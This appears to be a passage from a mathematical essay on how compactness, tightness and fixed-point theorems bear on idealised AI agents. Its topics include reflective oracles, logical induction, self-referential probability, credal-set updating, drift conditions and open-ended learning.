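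$$\max_{x \in X} \inf_{\nu \in E} V(x, \nu) = \inf_{w \in Y} \max_{x \in X} V(x, w).$$

The best guarantee of a worst-case agent is therefore the infimum, over all such priors, of the value that a Bayes-optimal agent expects. Because $Y$ need not be compact, there may be no prior that attains this infimum. For example, if environment $j$ always gives a total reward of $1/j$, the best guarantee and the infimum are both 0, but a Bayes-optimal agent expects a positive reward under every prior.

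### Strategies that are only finitely additive

The previous sections showed that finitely additive probabilities on the integers form a compact set. If we use them to supply the missing strategies in the larger-number game, the expected payoff can depend on which player's number we fix first. Suppose both players use finitely additive probabilities that give each single integer probability 0. For any fixed $n$ from the first player, the second player's number is larger with probability 1, so the first player's expected payoff is $-1$. Averaging over $n$ leaves it at $-1$. But if we fix the second player's number first, the first player's number is larger with probability 1 and the payoff is 1.

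For countably additive probabilities and bounded payoffs, Fubini's theorem makes the two calculations agree. Here they don't, so the rules must specify an order of integration. Once they do, Sion's theorem gives a value for every bounded payoff. Suppose we always average over the second player's moves first. For each fixed strategy of the second player, the result is a bounded function of the first player's move. Its expectation is then continuous in the first player's strategy, which belongs to a compact set. (The second side needs no separate continuity assumption, since we can give it a topology in which every linear function is continuous.)

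In the larger-number game, this order gives the value $-1$, and the opposite order gives 1. The order acts like a rule about who sees the other's number before choosing. Compactness provides a solution, but when the two players choose simultaneously, the original game does not determine which of the two solutions to use.

### Reflective oracles

Fixed points also let programs predict programs that are predicting them. A program can't always do this by simulation, because two programs that simulate each other run forever. Fallenstein and colleagues instead let programs consult an oracle. Given a rational number $p$ and a program $M$, which may itself consult the oracle, the oracle must answer 1 if $M$ returns 1 with probability above $p$, and 0 if the probability is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. They call the oracle reflective if all its answers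 are correct.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above 1/2, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 (yes) with probability $x$, the program returns 1 with probability $1 - x$. The oracle is wrong if $x$ is 0 or 1, but $x = 1/2$ is correct because the program then returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may randomise.

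To prove that one oracle can handle all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues describe each candidate solution by two lists of numbers in [0, 1]. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and the other gives the probability that each program returns 1. There are countably many programs and rational numbers, so the candidates form a countable product of intervals. This product is convex, and it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem.

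A set-valued map then revises the lists. The revised answer to $(M, p)$ is 1 if the second list gives $M$ a probability above $p$, and 0 if it gives one below $p$. If the two are equal, any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. The revised probability for a program depends on its next step. If the program tosses a coin, for example, the map averages the probabilities for its two possible next states. Each condition involves only finitely many entries, so it is preserved under limits in the product topology, and the map has a closed graph. The extended Kakutani theorem gives a fixed point, which is a reflective oracle.

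The oracle has to randomise because the theorem needs a convex set. The set of deterministic oracles is compact but not convex, and the contrary program shows that none of them is reflective.

Compactness guarantees a fixed point that assigns a number even to programs that never halt, but that number may be arbitrary. For a program in an endless loop, the fixed-point equations only require each state to have the same probability as the next. The number for any program lies between its probability of returning 1 and its probability of not returning 0. The probability of running forever acts like escaping mass, which the fixed point divides between the answers 0 and 1.

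An agent with two actions can use the oracle to choose an action that maximizes expected utility. Several such agents in one game play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues turn certain finite sets of questions into finite games whose equilibria give the correct answers. An agent with more actions can compare the first two, then the better one with the third, and so on. If its actions are the integers, these comparisons never end. The larger-number game has no equilibrium, so the method could not produce one there even if the comparisons ended.

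### Agents that expect each other to be Bayesian

Game theorists have long wanted to model players who learn about each other by Bayesian updating. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players approach equilibrium in repeated games if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", for instance if each gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. But each player's strategy is a best reply to its own beliefs, so we need a class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

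Large classes tend not to have this property. If a player considers every computable strategy its opponent might use, its best reply may not be computable. Adding that reply to the class changes what a player should believe, and therefore the best replies. Later authors proved several impossibility theorems about such classes.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with a reflective oracle. The paper's class of strategies contains those that a program can compute with the oracle's help, including every computable strategy and a Bayes-optimal strategy for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone.

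This convergence relies on the merging of opinions described earlier. The true play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs, so those beliefs merge with it. Each player's predictions therefore become accurate, and its strategy becomes nearly a best reply to what the others do. If the players don't know the game, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws an environment from its posterior and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. These agents also converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium.

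The paper assumes finite sets of actions and percepts, and the result can't hold for integer actions in general. In the repeated larger-number game, each player can win almost every round in expectation against any known strategy by naming a large enough number after every history. As in the single game, there is no $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium for $\varepsilon < 1$, so players have no such equilibrium to converge to.

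At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means a program can approximate its answers with guesses that eventually converge. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) regard this as a major advantage of the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle. Ordinary AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so unlike the reflective version, it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. They call the reflective version's unlimited need for computation a serious limitation.

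Another limitation is that all the agents share one oracle. In a game with several equilibria, different oracles can correspond to different ones. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a consistent set of predictions exists, but not that agents who reason separately will arrive at the same one.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, uses a fixed point to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Its algorithm treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and each day the algorithm sets prices so that no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

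On a given day, let $v_\phi$ be the price of sentence $\phi$ and let $T_\phi(v)$ be the number of shares that a trader would buy at prices $v$, with negative numbers for sales. The trader deals in only finitely many sentences, so the possible price lists form a finite-dimensional cube. The proof adjusts each price in the direction of the trade and keeps it between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{fix}(v)_\phi = \max\big(0,\; \min(1,\; v_\phi + T_\phi(v))\big).$$

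This map has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem if $T$ is continuous. At the fixed point, a trader who buys shares must pay 1 for each, since otherwise the price would rise, and a trader who sells must receive 0. The trader therefore can't profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The algorithm needs only a good approximation to these prices. On day $n$ it searches through rational prices until it finds some that limit the trader's profit to $2^{-n}$, so the total profit stays below 1. It combines all efficiently computable traders into a single trader, with a budget and a weight for each, to defeat them all at once.

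Continuity excludes traders whose orders jump as the price changes. Suppose a trader buys one share in a sentence when the price is below 1/2 and otherwise sells one. At any price, the trader gains at least 1/2 if the sentence is true after it buys or false after it sells. If the trader instead buys $10(1/2 - v)$ shares at price $v$, it makes no trade at 1/2 and so can't profit at that price.

Compactness also requires a bound on payoffs. Suppose a share pays $n$, where $n$ could be any positive integer, and a trader buys one share whatever the price. For any price, some outcome pays more, so the trader could profit. A share in a sentence pays at most 1, so a trader who buys it at price 1 cannot profit.

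The number of sentences matters less. If the trader dealt in infinitely many sentences on one day, the cube would still be compact in the product topology, and a fixed point would exist as long as each $T_\phi$ were continuous in that topology. But to compute the prices, the algorithm checks possible profits under every combination of truth values for the traded sentences, which it can do only if there are finitely many.

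### A probabilistic truth predicate

Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a liar sentence, which is true exactly when it isn't true. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. In its announcement of their draft, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

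The goal is to find a coherent assignment $P$ of probabilities to sentences in a language that has its own symbol for $P$. Coherent means that $P$ comes from a probability distribution over models of the theory. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why $P$ can't describe itself exactly. Let $G$ be the sentence "the probability of $G$ is less than 1". If $P$ gave every true statement about its own values probability 1 and every false one probability 0, then $P(G)$ would be 1 exactly when it was less than 1.

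Christiano and colleagues instead require that for all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(\phi) < b \;\Longrightarrow\; P\big(\text{"the probability of } \phi \text{ lies between } a \text{ and } b\text{"}\big) = 1.$$

The coherent assignments form a closed, convex subset of a product of intervals, one for each sentence, so this subset is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. A set-valued map sends each assignment to the set of assignments that correctly describe it in this sense. This map has a closed graph, and Kakutani's theorem gives an assignment that correctly describes itself.

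The fixed point can treat "for all $n$" incorrectly. An assignment respects "for all $n$" if the probability that every positive integer has some property is the limit of the probabilities that $1, \ldots, N$ all have it. The set of such assignments is convex but not closed. Suppose the language has a name $c$ for an unspecified positive integer, and let $P_k$ be the assignment given by the ordinary integers with $c = k$. Each $P_k$ respects "for all $n$". By compactness, some subsequence converges on every sentence. The limit does not respect "for all $n$", because it gives probability 1 to "$c$ is not $n$" for each $n$ and also to "$c$ equals some $n$". The statements about pressing a button in the procrastination paradox have the same structure.

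Kakutani's theorem therefore can't guarantee a fixed point that respects "for all $n$", and the sentence $G$ shows that none exists. If $P(G)$ were below 1, the requirement would give probability 1 to "the probability of $G$ is less than 1", which is $G$ itself. So $P(G) = 1$. Since 1 lies between $1 - 1/n$ and 2, the requirement also gives probability 1 to "the probability of $G$ is above $1 - 1/n$" for each $n$. But $G$ is equivalent, by arithmetic, to "the probability of $G$ is at most $1 - 1/n$ for some $n$". So $P$ gives this claim probability 1, although it gives probability 0 to the inequality for each particular $n$.

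In effect, $P$ assigns probability 1 to the claim that $P(G)$ is infinitesimally less than 1. That error avoids the paradox. $P$ also can't assign probability 1 to the claim that it meets the requirement in general, because doing so would lead to a contradiction.

Compactness is also used to choose among fixed points. Kakutani's theorem may give many, and an agent has to choose one to compute or define it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* keeps the fixed points that give the first sentence in a list the smallest probability, then, among those, the ones that give the second sentence the smallest probability, and so on. The set of fixed points is closed and therefore compact, so each minimum exists. The sets kept at each step are non-empty, compact and nested, so they have a point in common.

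### Updating a credal set

A worst-case agent may update its credal set repeatedly. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies when such updates have a fixed point, which is a credal set that the update leaves unchanged. It shows that if the space of outcomes is a compact metric space, then so is the space of credal sets over it, under the Hausdorff distance. (Two sets lie within Hausdorff distance $r$ if every member of each lies within about $r$ of some member of the other.) It also shows that the space of credal sets corresponds to a compact convex set of number sequences, so every continuous update has a fixed point by the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem.

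Without continuity, the update may again have no fixed point. With two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities for the first outcome. In one of their examples, the update raises both ends of the interval by $\delta$ if the upper end is below $1 - \delta$. Otherwise it lowers both ends by $\delta$, stopping the lower end at 0. The upper end always moves, so the update changes every credal set.

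On the positive integers, even a continuous update may have no fixed credal set. One example is the update that adds 1 to every outcome. If a credal set were fixed, then for every $k$, each of its members would come from some member by $k$ shifts and would therefore give the integers up to $k$ probability 0. No probability distribution on the positive integers can do this for every $k$. An earlier version of the paper suggested compactifying noncompact spaces. Here that produces a fixed point, "$\infty$ for certain", which again may not correspond to any possible outcome.

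A fixed point can also be uninformative. An agent that starts with the set of all priors, for example, learns nothing from Bayesian updating with a positive continuous likelihood. Caprio and colleagues point out that this set is fixed under the update, since every posterior in the set comes from some prior in it.

### Contraction instead of compactness

Stefan Banach's theorem replaces compactness with completeness and a stronger condition on the map. If a map on a complete metric space multiplies every distance by at most a fixed $q < 1$, it has exactly one fixed point. Repeated application of the map converges to that point from any starting point, and after $n$ steps the remaining distance is at most $q^n$ times the initial distance.

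We can turn the shift $S$ into such a map by letting the agent restart from 1 with probability 1/2. The new map sends $P$ to $\tfrac12\delta_1 + \tfrac12 S(P)$, where $\delta_1$ is the distribution that puts all its probability on 1. This map halves total variation distances. Its fixed point gives each positive integer $n$ probability $2^{-n}$, even though the set of distributions is still not compact.

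Discounting has the same effect on an agent's values. Suppose the agent starts with a bounded value for each state and updates it to the supremum, over actions, of the present reward plus $\gamma < 1$ times the expected value of the next state. If rewards are bounded, this update multiplies the largest difference between two lists of values by at most $\gamma$. It therefore has a unique fixed point, even with countably many states and actions. The fixed point gives the optimal values, but with infinitely many actions there may be no policy that attains them.

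A map that brings every pair of points closer together may still have no fixed point. An example is $x + 1/x$ on the half-line from 1 upwards, where the reduction becomes negligible for large $x$. Michael Edelstein proved that on a compact space such a map has a unique fixed point, to which its iterates converge. Caprio and colleagues apply this theorem to credal sets over a compact space. For other Polish spaces, they use a version of Banach's theorem that requires uniform control over the shrinkage.

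Bayesian updating doesn't generally provide this contraction. Suppose two agents have odds of 1:1 and 4:1 in favour of a hypothesis, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Their odds become 3:1 and 12:1, which still differ by a factor of 4. An earlier version of the paper by Caprio and colleagues claimed that updating on a likelihood with positive upper and lower bounds is a contraction in Hilbert's projective metric, which is based on such ratios. The current version proves that updating both agents on the same likelihood leaves this distance unchanged.

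### Order instead of continuity

Tarski also proved a fixed-point theorem that needs neither compactness nor continuity. It applies to complete lattices, which are ordered sets in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Every order-preserving map from a complete lattice to itself has a least and a greatest fixed point.

The closed convex sets of distributions, or credal sets, that lie between two given credal sets $\mathcal{A} \subseteq \mathcal{B}$ form a complete lattice under inclusion. An update preserves this order if enlarging the initial credal set never removes a distribution from the updated one. Caprio and colleagues prove that if such an update is also continuous and $\mathcal{B}$ is compact, repeated updates converge to the least fixed point when they start from $\mathcal{A}$ and to the greatest when they start from $\mathcal{B}$.

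On the integers, the least fixed point can exist even though repeated updates never get near it. Suppose an agent first allows only the distribution "1 for certain", and each update adds the shifted versions of all the distributions it allowed before, along with their mixtures. After $k$ updates, the agent allows every distribution on the integers from 1 to $k + 1$. The least fixed point is the set of all distributions on the positive integers. For every $k$, this set contains "$n$ for certain" with $n > k + 1$, which is at the maximum distance from every distribution the agent allows after $k$ updates. This couldn't happen if $\mathcal{B}$ were compact.

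Order offers another approach to self-reference. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* adapts Saul Kripke's construction for truth, which starts with no sentences settled and repeatedly settles those whose status follows from what is already settled. Settling more sentences never unsettles others, so the process reaches a fixed point by order alone. The result can be less informative than the assignment from Kakutani's theorem, because for some sentences it may establish only that the probability is between 0 and 1 inclusive.

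## Does an open-ended environment meet the weaker conditions?

Many of the earlier results assume tightness instead of compactness. Whether an environment that never stops producing novelty is tight enough depends on the agent's goal. If the agent discounts the future, the possibilities at each date only have to be tight separately, and many open-ended environments meet this condition. If it cares about long-run averages, one compact set has to hold nearly all the probability in the long run, so novelty has to become rare.

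### Growth on a known schedule

Suppose an agent writes one text of up to $2^t$ characters at each step $t$. This limit grows without bound, so no finite set contains every text the agent might write. But each step allows only finitely many texts, so the space of infinite sequences of texts is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. The same holds whenever the options at step $t$ lie in a compact set $K_t$ known in advance, however fast these sets grow.

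When histories are sequences of positive integers, every compact set of them has a schedule of this kind, because the entry at date $t$ is a continuous function of the sequence and so has a largest value $b_t$ on the set. A closed set of these sequences is therefore compact exactly when some schedule $b_1, b_2, \ldots$ bounds its entries.

For payoffs, the speed of growth does matter. Let the reward at step $t$ have weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the reward at step $t$ is at most $t^2$, the weighted total is at most 171 and the value is still continuous. But if an agent can collect a single reward of $1.2^t$ by waiting until step $t$, that reward is worth $0.1 \cdot 1.08^t$ at the start. The agent always gains by waiting longer, so it has no best policy.

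### Tightness at each date

Even if nothing strictly limits the options at each step, a limit may still hold with high probability. A family of distributions over infinite sequences is tight exactly when, for every $t$, the distributions of the $t$th entry form a tight family.

To prove this, suppose first that the family is tight at each date, and fix $\varepsilon > 0$. For each $t = 1, 2, \ldots$, choose a compact set $K_t$ that contains the $t$th entry with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon/2^t$ under every member of the family. The sequences whose entries all lie in these sets form a compact set. Under every member, the probability of a sequence outside it is at most

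$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{4} + \frac{\varepsilon}{8} + \cdots = \varepsilon,$$

even if the entries depend on one another. Conversely, suppose some compact set of sequences holds all but $\varepsilon$ of the probability under every member. The $t$th entries of those sequences form a compact set too, because continuous maps send compact sets to compact sets, and it holds at least as much of the probability at date $t$.

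*Mutually c-Conjugate Potentials in Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (2026) proves a version for $K$ coordinates by allowing an error of $\varepsilon/K$ in each. With infinitely many dates, the errors have to shrink so that their sum stays within $\varepsilon$. An appendix to *Solutions to the stochastic thin-film equation for initial values with non-full support* (2023) states the result for countable products.

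For example, let each observation independently equal $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$. Observation $t$ exceeds $t + 10$ with probability $2^{-(t+10)}$, and these probabilities sum to $2^{-10}$. So the schedule $t + 10$ contains the whole infinite history with probability above 99.9%. No constant bound would work, because the observations eventually exceed any fixed number.

For an agent with finitely many actions, it is enough to check tightness one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a class of environments with integer observations, and after each history and action, the class's distributions for the next observation are tight. Then the distributions over whole histories are tight too, across all the environments and all policies. The proof builds a tree of likely histories, as in the section on infinite action sets, but allows an error of $\varepsilon/2^t$ at step $t$ and continues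 the tree indefinitely. Each history in the tree has only finitely many one-step extensions, so the infinite paths through the tree form a compact set.

A discounted goal requires no more tightness than this. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards in [0, 1], everything after the first 459 steps changes the value by at most 0.01, so the size of the sets $K_t$ doesn't matter after that. An agent with integer observations can prepare for finitely many histories and lose little by acting arbitrarily in all the others.

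### The random walk

A simple random walk starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, with equal probability. After $t$ steps it lies between $-t$ and $t$, so it has a strict growth schedule and is tight at each date. Uniform tightness over dates would require, for each $\varepsilon > 0$, one finite set that contains the walk's position with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ at every date. The walk doesn't meet this condition, because the probability that it is within any fixed distance of 0 tends to 0. For a distance of 10, this probability is about 9% after 10,000 steps and 0.9% after a million.

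Rewards can therefore converge to 0 at every position while their long-run averages do not. Suppose an agent receives 1 whenever the walk is more than $N$ away from 0, and 0 otherwise. Its long-run average reward is 1 for every $N$, although the reward at any given position is 0 once $N$ is large enough. The limit inferior in the section on infra-Bayesianism had the same defect.

The walk also has no stationary distribution, which is a distribution over positions that another step leaves unchanged. Hairer (2021) points out in *Convergence of Markov Processes* that no position could have the highest probability in such a distribution. Each position's probability would be the average of its two neighbours' probabilities, so the neighbours of a most probable position would have to be equally probable, and so would their neighbours, and so on. All integers would then have the same probability,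 which is impossible. The walk nevertheless returns to 0 infinitely often with probability 1.

Hanneke's condition $C_1$, from the section on learning, has an equivalent form that directly limits novelty. For every division of the possible inputs into countably many kinds, the long-run frequency of kinds that did not appear in the first $n$ steps must tend to 0 as $n$ grows. All stationary processes satisfy this condition. The random walk doesn't, because it eventually spends nearly all its time at positions it had not visited by step $n$, so nobody can learn an arbitrary function of its position from labels that stop at some point.

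The walk is much easier to learn from if feedback continues. In 10,000 steps it visits only about 160 different positions, and the share of steps that reach a new position tends to 0. It therefore satisfies the weaker condition $C_2$, which is enough for an agent with finitely many actions and bounded rewards to learn to act well.

### A drift test

One way to prove tightness uniformly over dates is to find a quantity that tends to fall whenever it is large. Let $V \ge 0$ be a function of the state, and suppose the expected next value of $V$ from every state is at most $0.9V + 1$. Mathematicians call this bound a drift condition and $V$ a Lyapunov function. If $V$ starts at or below 10, its mean after one step is at most $0.9 \cdot 10 + 1 = 10$. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the mean never exceeds 10. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $V$ is at least 1,000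 at any given date is at most 1%. If the states with $V \le c$ form a compact set for every $c$, the process is tight uniformly over dates.

The 1% applies to each date separately, so $V$ may still exceed 1,000 at some point in a long enough run. But it tends to come back down. If $V$ starts at 1,000, the bound on its mean falls to about 15 after 50 steps.

Hairer (2008), in *Ergodic theory for Stochastic PDEs*, describes a process that can pass this test, the autoregressive process

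$$X_{t+1} = \alpha X_t + \xi_t,$$

where the shocks $\xi_t$ are independent and have the same distribution. If $\alpha = 0.9$ and the shocks have an average size of at most 1, then $V = |X|$ satisfies the drift condition. The shocks may be arbitrarily large, so there may be no strict bound on $X$ at any date. If they are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and $X$ starts at 0, its standard deviation never exceeds 2.3. For $\alpha = 0.99$ the limit is 7.1, and for $\alpha = 1$ the process is a random walk whose standard deviation grows forever.

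A small pull towards the origin changes the simple random walk's behaviour. Suppose that, away from 0, the walk moves towards 0 with probability 0.6 and away with probability 0.4. Then $V = 5|x|$ falls by 1 per step on average, and in the long run the walk spends only about 1.4% of its time more than 10 away from 0, compared with 100% without the pull.

If an agent can influence the state, the drift condition has to hold for every action, with the same $V$ and the same constants, to ensure tightness under every policy. It can't hold in the stay-or-advance chain from the section on infinite action sets, because an agent that always advances leaves every finite set of states.

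It also isn't enough for each set where $V$ stays below a fixed level to be bounded. Suppose the state at date $t$ is the point $e_t$ of the unit ball in the first section, and let $V$ be the distance from the zero sequence. Then $V$ always equals 1, which satisfies the inequality, but no subsequence of the states converges, so the process isn't tight. The drift test can therefore miss novelty that consists of new kinds of thing instead of larger numbers. Szarek (2018), in *Feller Processes on non-locally compact spaces*, shows that a stationary distribution exists in such spaces under two further conditions. The process must spend a positive share of its time in every neighbourhood of some point, and small changes in its starting state must have small effects, uniformly over all later dates.

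### From tightness to a stationary distribution

The Krylov–Bogoliubov theorem derives a stationary distribution from tightness and continuity. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of the state at date $t$, and let

$$A_T = \frac{P_0 + P_1 + \cdots + P_{T-1}}{T}.$$

If the $P_t$ are tight uniformly over dates, so are the averages $A_T$, and by Prokhorov's theorem a subsequence of these averages converges weakly to some distribution $\pi$. Moving one step ahead changes $A_T$ by $(P_T - P_0)/T$, which tends to 0. So another step leaves $\pi$ unchanged, provided that the distribution of the next state varies weakly continuously with the present state (the Feller property).

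Hairer's 2021 notes give an example of a process on a compact space that has no stationary distribution because it isn't continuous. The process, on [0, 1], moves from $x$ to $x/2$ if $x > 0$, and from 0 to 1. From any starting point, the averages $A_T$ converge to the distribution that puts all probability on 0, which isn't stationary because 0 leads to 1. No other distribution is stationary either. Nothing leads to 0, so a stationary distribution would give the point 0 no probability. Only 0 leads to points above 1/2, so those would have no probability either, then the points above 1/4, and so on, until no probability was left anywhere. If we treat 0 as an isolated point, the process becomes continuous, but the space is no longer compact and the process is no longer tight. *Weak ergodic theorem for Markov chains without invariant countably additive measures* (2018) studies another discontinuous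 process on [0, 1], whose only stationary probabilities are finitely but not countably additive.

The theorem requires only the averages to be tight. A process that visits the integer $n$ at step $2^n$ and is otherwise at 0 isn't tight uniformly over dates, but its averages are tight because the visits become so rare. *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations* (2021) states the theorem in this form and notes that it is hard to apply directly because it requires some prior knowledge of the process's behaviour. Drift conditions are useful for this reason. Applied papers may instead assume compactness. *Invariant Causal Routing for Governing Social Norms in Online Market Economies* (2026) assumes a compact state space and the Feller property, which makes tightness automatic. That assumption would need justification in a market where participants keep inventing products.

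Harris's theorem, in Hairer's version, keeps the drift condition but replaces continuity with an overlap condition. For every $R$, there is some $\delta > 0$ such that the next-state distributions from any two states with $V(x) + V(y) \le R$ overlap by at least $\delta$. The process then has exactly one stationary distribution and converges to it exponentially fast. The autoregressive process with normal shocks meets both conditions when its coefficient $\alpha$ satisfies $|\alpha| < 1$.

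Perfect memory alone can rule out a stationary distribution. If the state includes the agent's whole history, the state grows longer at every step and never recurs, even if the agent only ever sees two lights. A stationary distribution can exist only for a summary of the history, such as the agent's position or its last ten observations.

### A definition based on useful information

Some definitions base open-endedness on novelty to an observer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) requires that a system's outputs become ever harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, and that a longer record of outputs improves an observer's predictions. A simple random walk meets both requirements. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that such novelty need not help an agent do better.

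One definition of open-endedness covers bandits whose payoffs depend on an unknown parameter $\theta$. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward $\rho$ is the least information about $\theta$ that an agent needs to choose an action with expected reward at least $\rho$. A bandit is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its expected rewards over the first $T$ steps grow in proportion to $T$. A bandit with infinitely many arms can fail to be open-ended, because if the arms' mean payoffs are independent draws from one distribution, the average bit-equivalent is at most $\ln T$.

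In Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example, an agent chooses any finite set of items from an infinite list. Each item's value is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and variance 1, and the reward is the total value of the chosen items plus noise. An agent that knew the values of the first $m$ items could choose those with positive values and expect a reward of about $0.083m$. No choice is best, because there is always another item with a positive value to add.

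Thompson sampling fails here because the best set for the item values it draws would be infinite. If it is restricted to the first $M$ items, the expected reward tends to $-\infty$ as $M$ grows, because each item that the agent knows nothing about has a 16% chance of a positive draw, and including it lowers the reward by 1 on average. If $M$ stays fixed, the average bit-equivalent can't exceed $M \ln 2$. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a limit $m_t$ that grows at a suitable rate achieves open-ended learning. This is a growth schedule like the one for texts. The agent has finitely many choices at each step, so its possible sequences of actions form a compact space.

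Uniform tightness, by contrast, is incompatible with open-ended learning in Zhu and Van Roy's variant with rewards of 0 and 1, where the chance of a 1 is a logistic function of the chosen items' total value. Suppose one finite set of actions contained the agent's choice with probability at least 1/2 at every date. Even the best action in that set has some chance of earning 0, so the agent's expected reward would stay below 1 by a fixed margin. An agent that knew the values of some fixed number of items could do as well, so the bit-equivalent would stay bounded. To keep learning in Zhu and Van Roy's sense, the agent has to keep moving beyond every finite set of actions. Their definition doesn't yet cover environments with a changing state.

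### Cases that no such condition covers

Tightness fails at the first date if the agent's class contains, for every $n$, an environment whose first observation is certain to be $n$. A drift condition doesn't fix this. If $V$ starts at $n$ and drifts down as before, the bound on its mean after $t$ steps is $10 + 0.9^t(n - 10)$. Each environment eventually settles down, but there is no date by which all of them have done so. Infra-Bayesianism excludes such a class because the class amounts to total ignorance about an integer.

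The agent may also know that its environment grows but not how fast. Suppose the first observation is at most 10 and each later one is at most $k$ times the one before. If $k$ is at most 100, the schedule $10 \cdot 100^{t-1}$ works. If $k$ could be any integer, the class isn't tight at the second date. A list of candidate schedules doesn't help either, because a sequence whose $t$th entry exceeds the $t$th schedule's limit at date $t$ violates every schedule on the list.

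A Bayesian agent always has a schedule, whether or not it has grounds for one, because its prior and policy give a single distribution over histories, and any single distribution on a Polish space is tight. In the example with probabilities $2^{-n}$, the agent is 99.9% sure that, for every $t$, observation $t$ will not exceed $t + 10$. Finite evidence can't show that this confidence is justified, since any finite record is compatible both with a process that stays bounded from then on and with one that outgrows the schedule.

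The hardest case is a hypothesis nobody has formulated. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that a system can keep improving its predictions within a fixed language without becoming able to construct a new language. A universal prior is a partial answer, because it assigns weight to every computable hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of. But no program can compute that prior exactly, and a real agent can examine only finitely many hypotheses at a time.

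An agent could instead reserve 1% of its prior for "none of the above", but it then has to decide what this hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis allows every sequence of observations, tightness fails when the observations are integers. It holds when they come from a camera with a fixed number of pixels and colours, because the camera can produce only finitely many images. Compactness then holds however many new concepts there are, because whatever they describe can reach the agent only through those images. But such a hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible outcome, so it can't help the agent choose until the agent can rule out some sequences.
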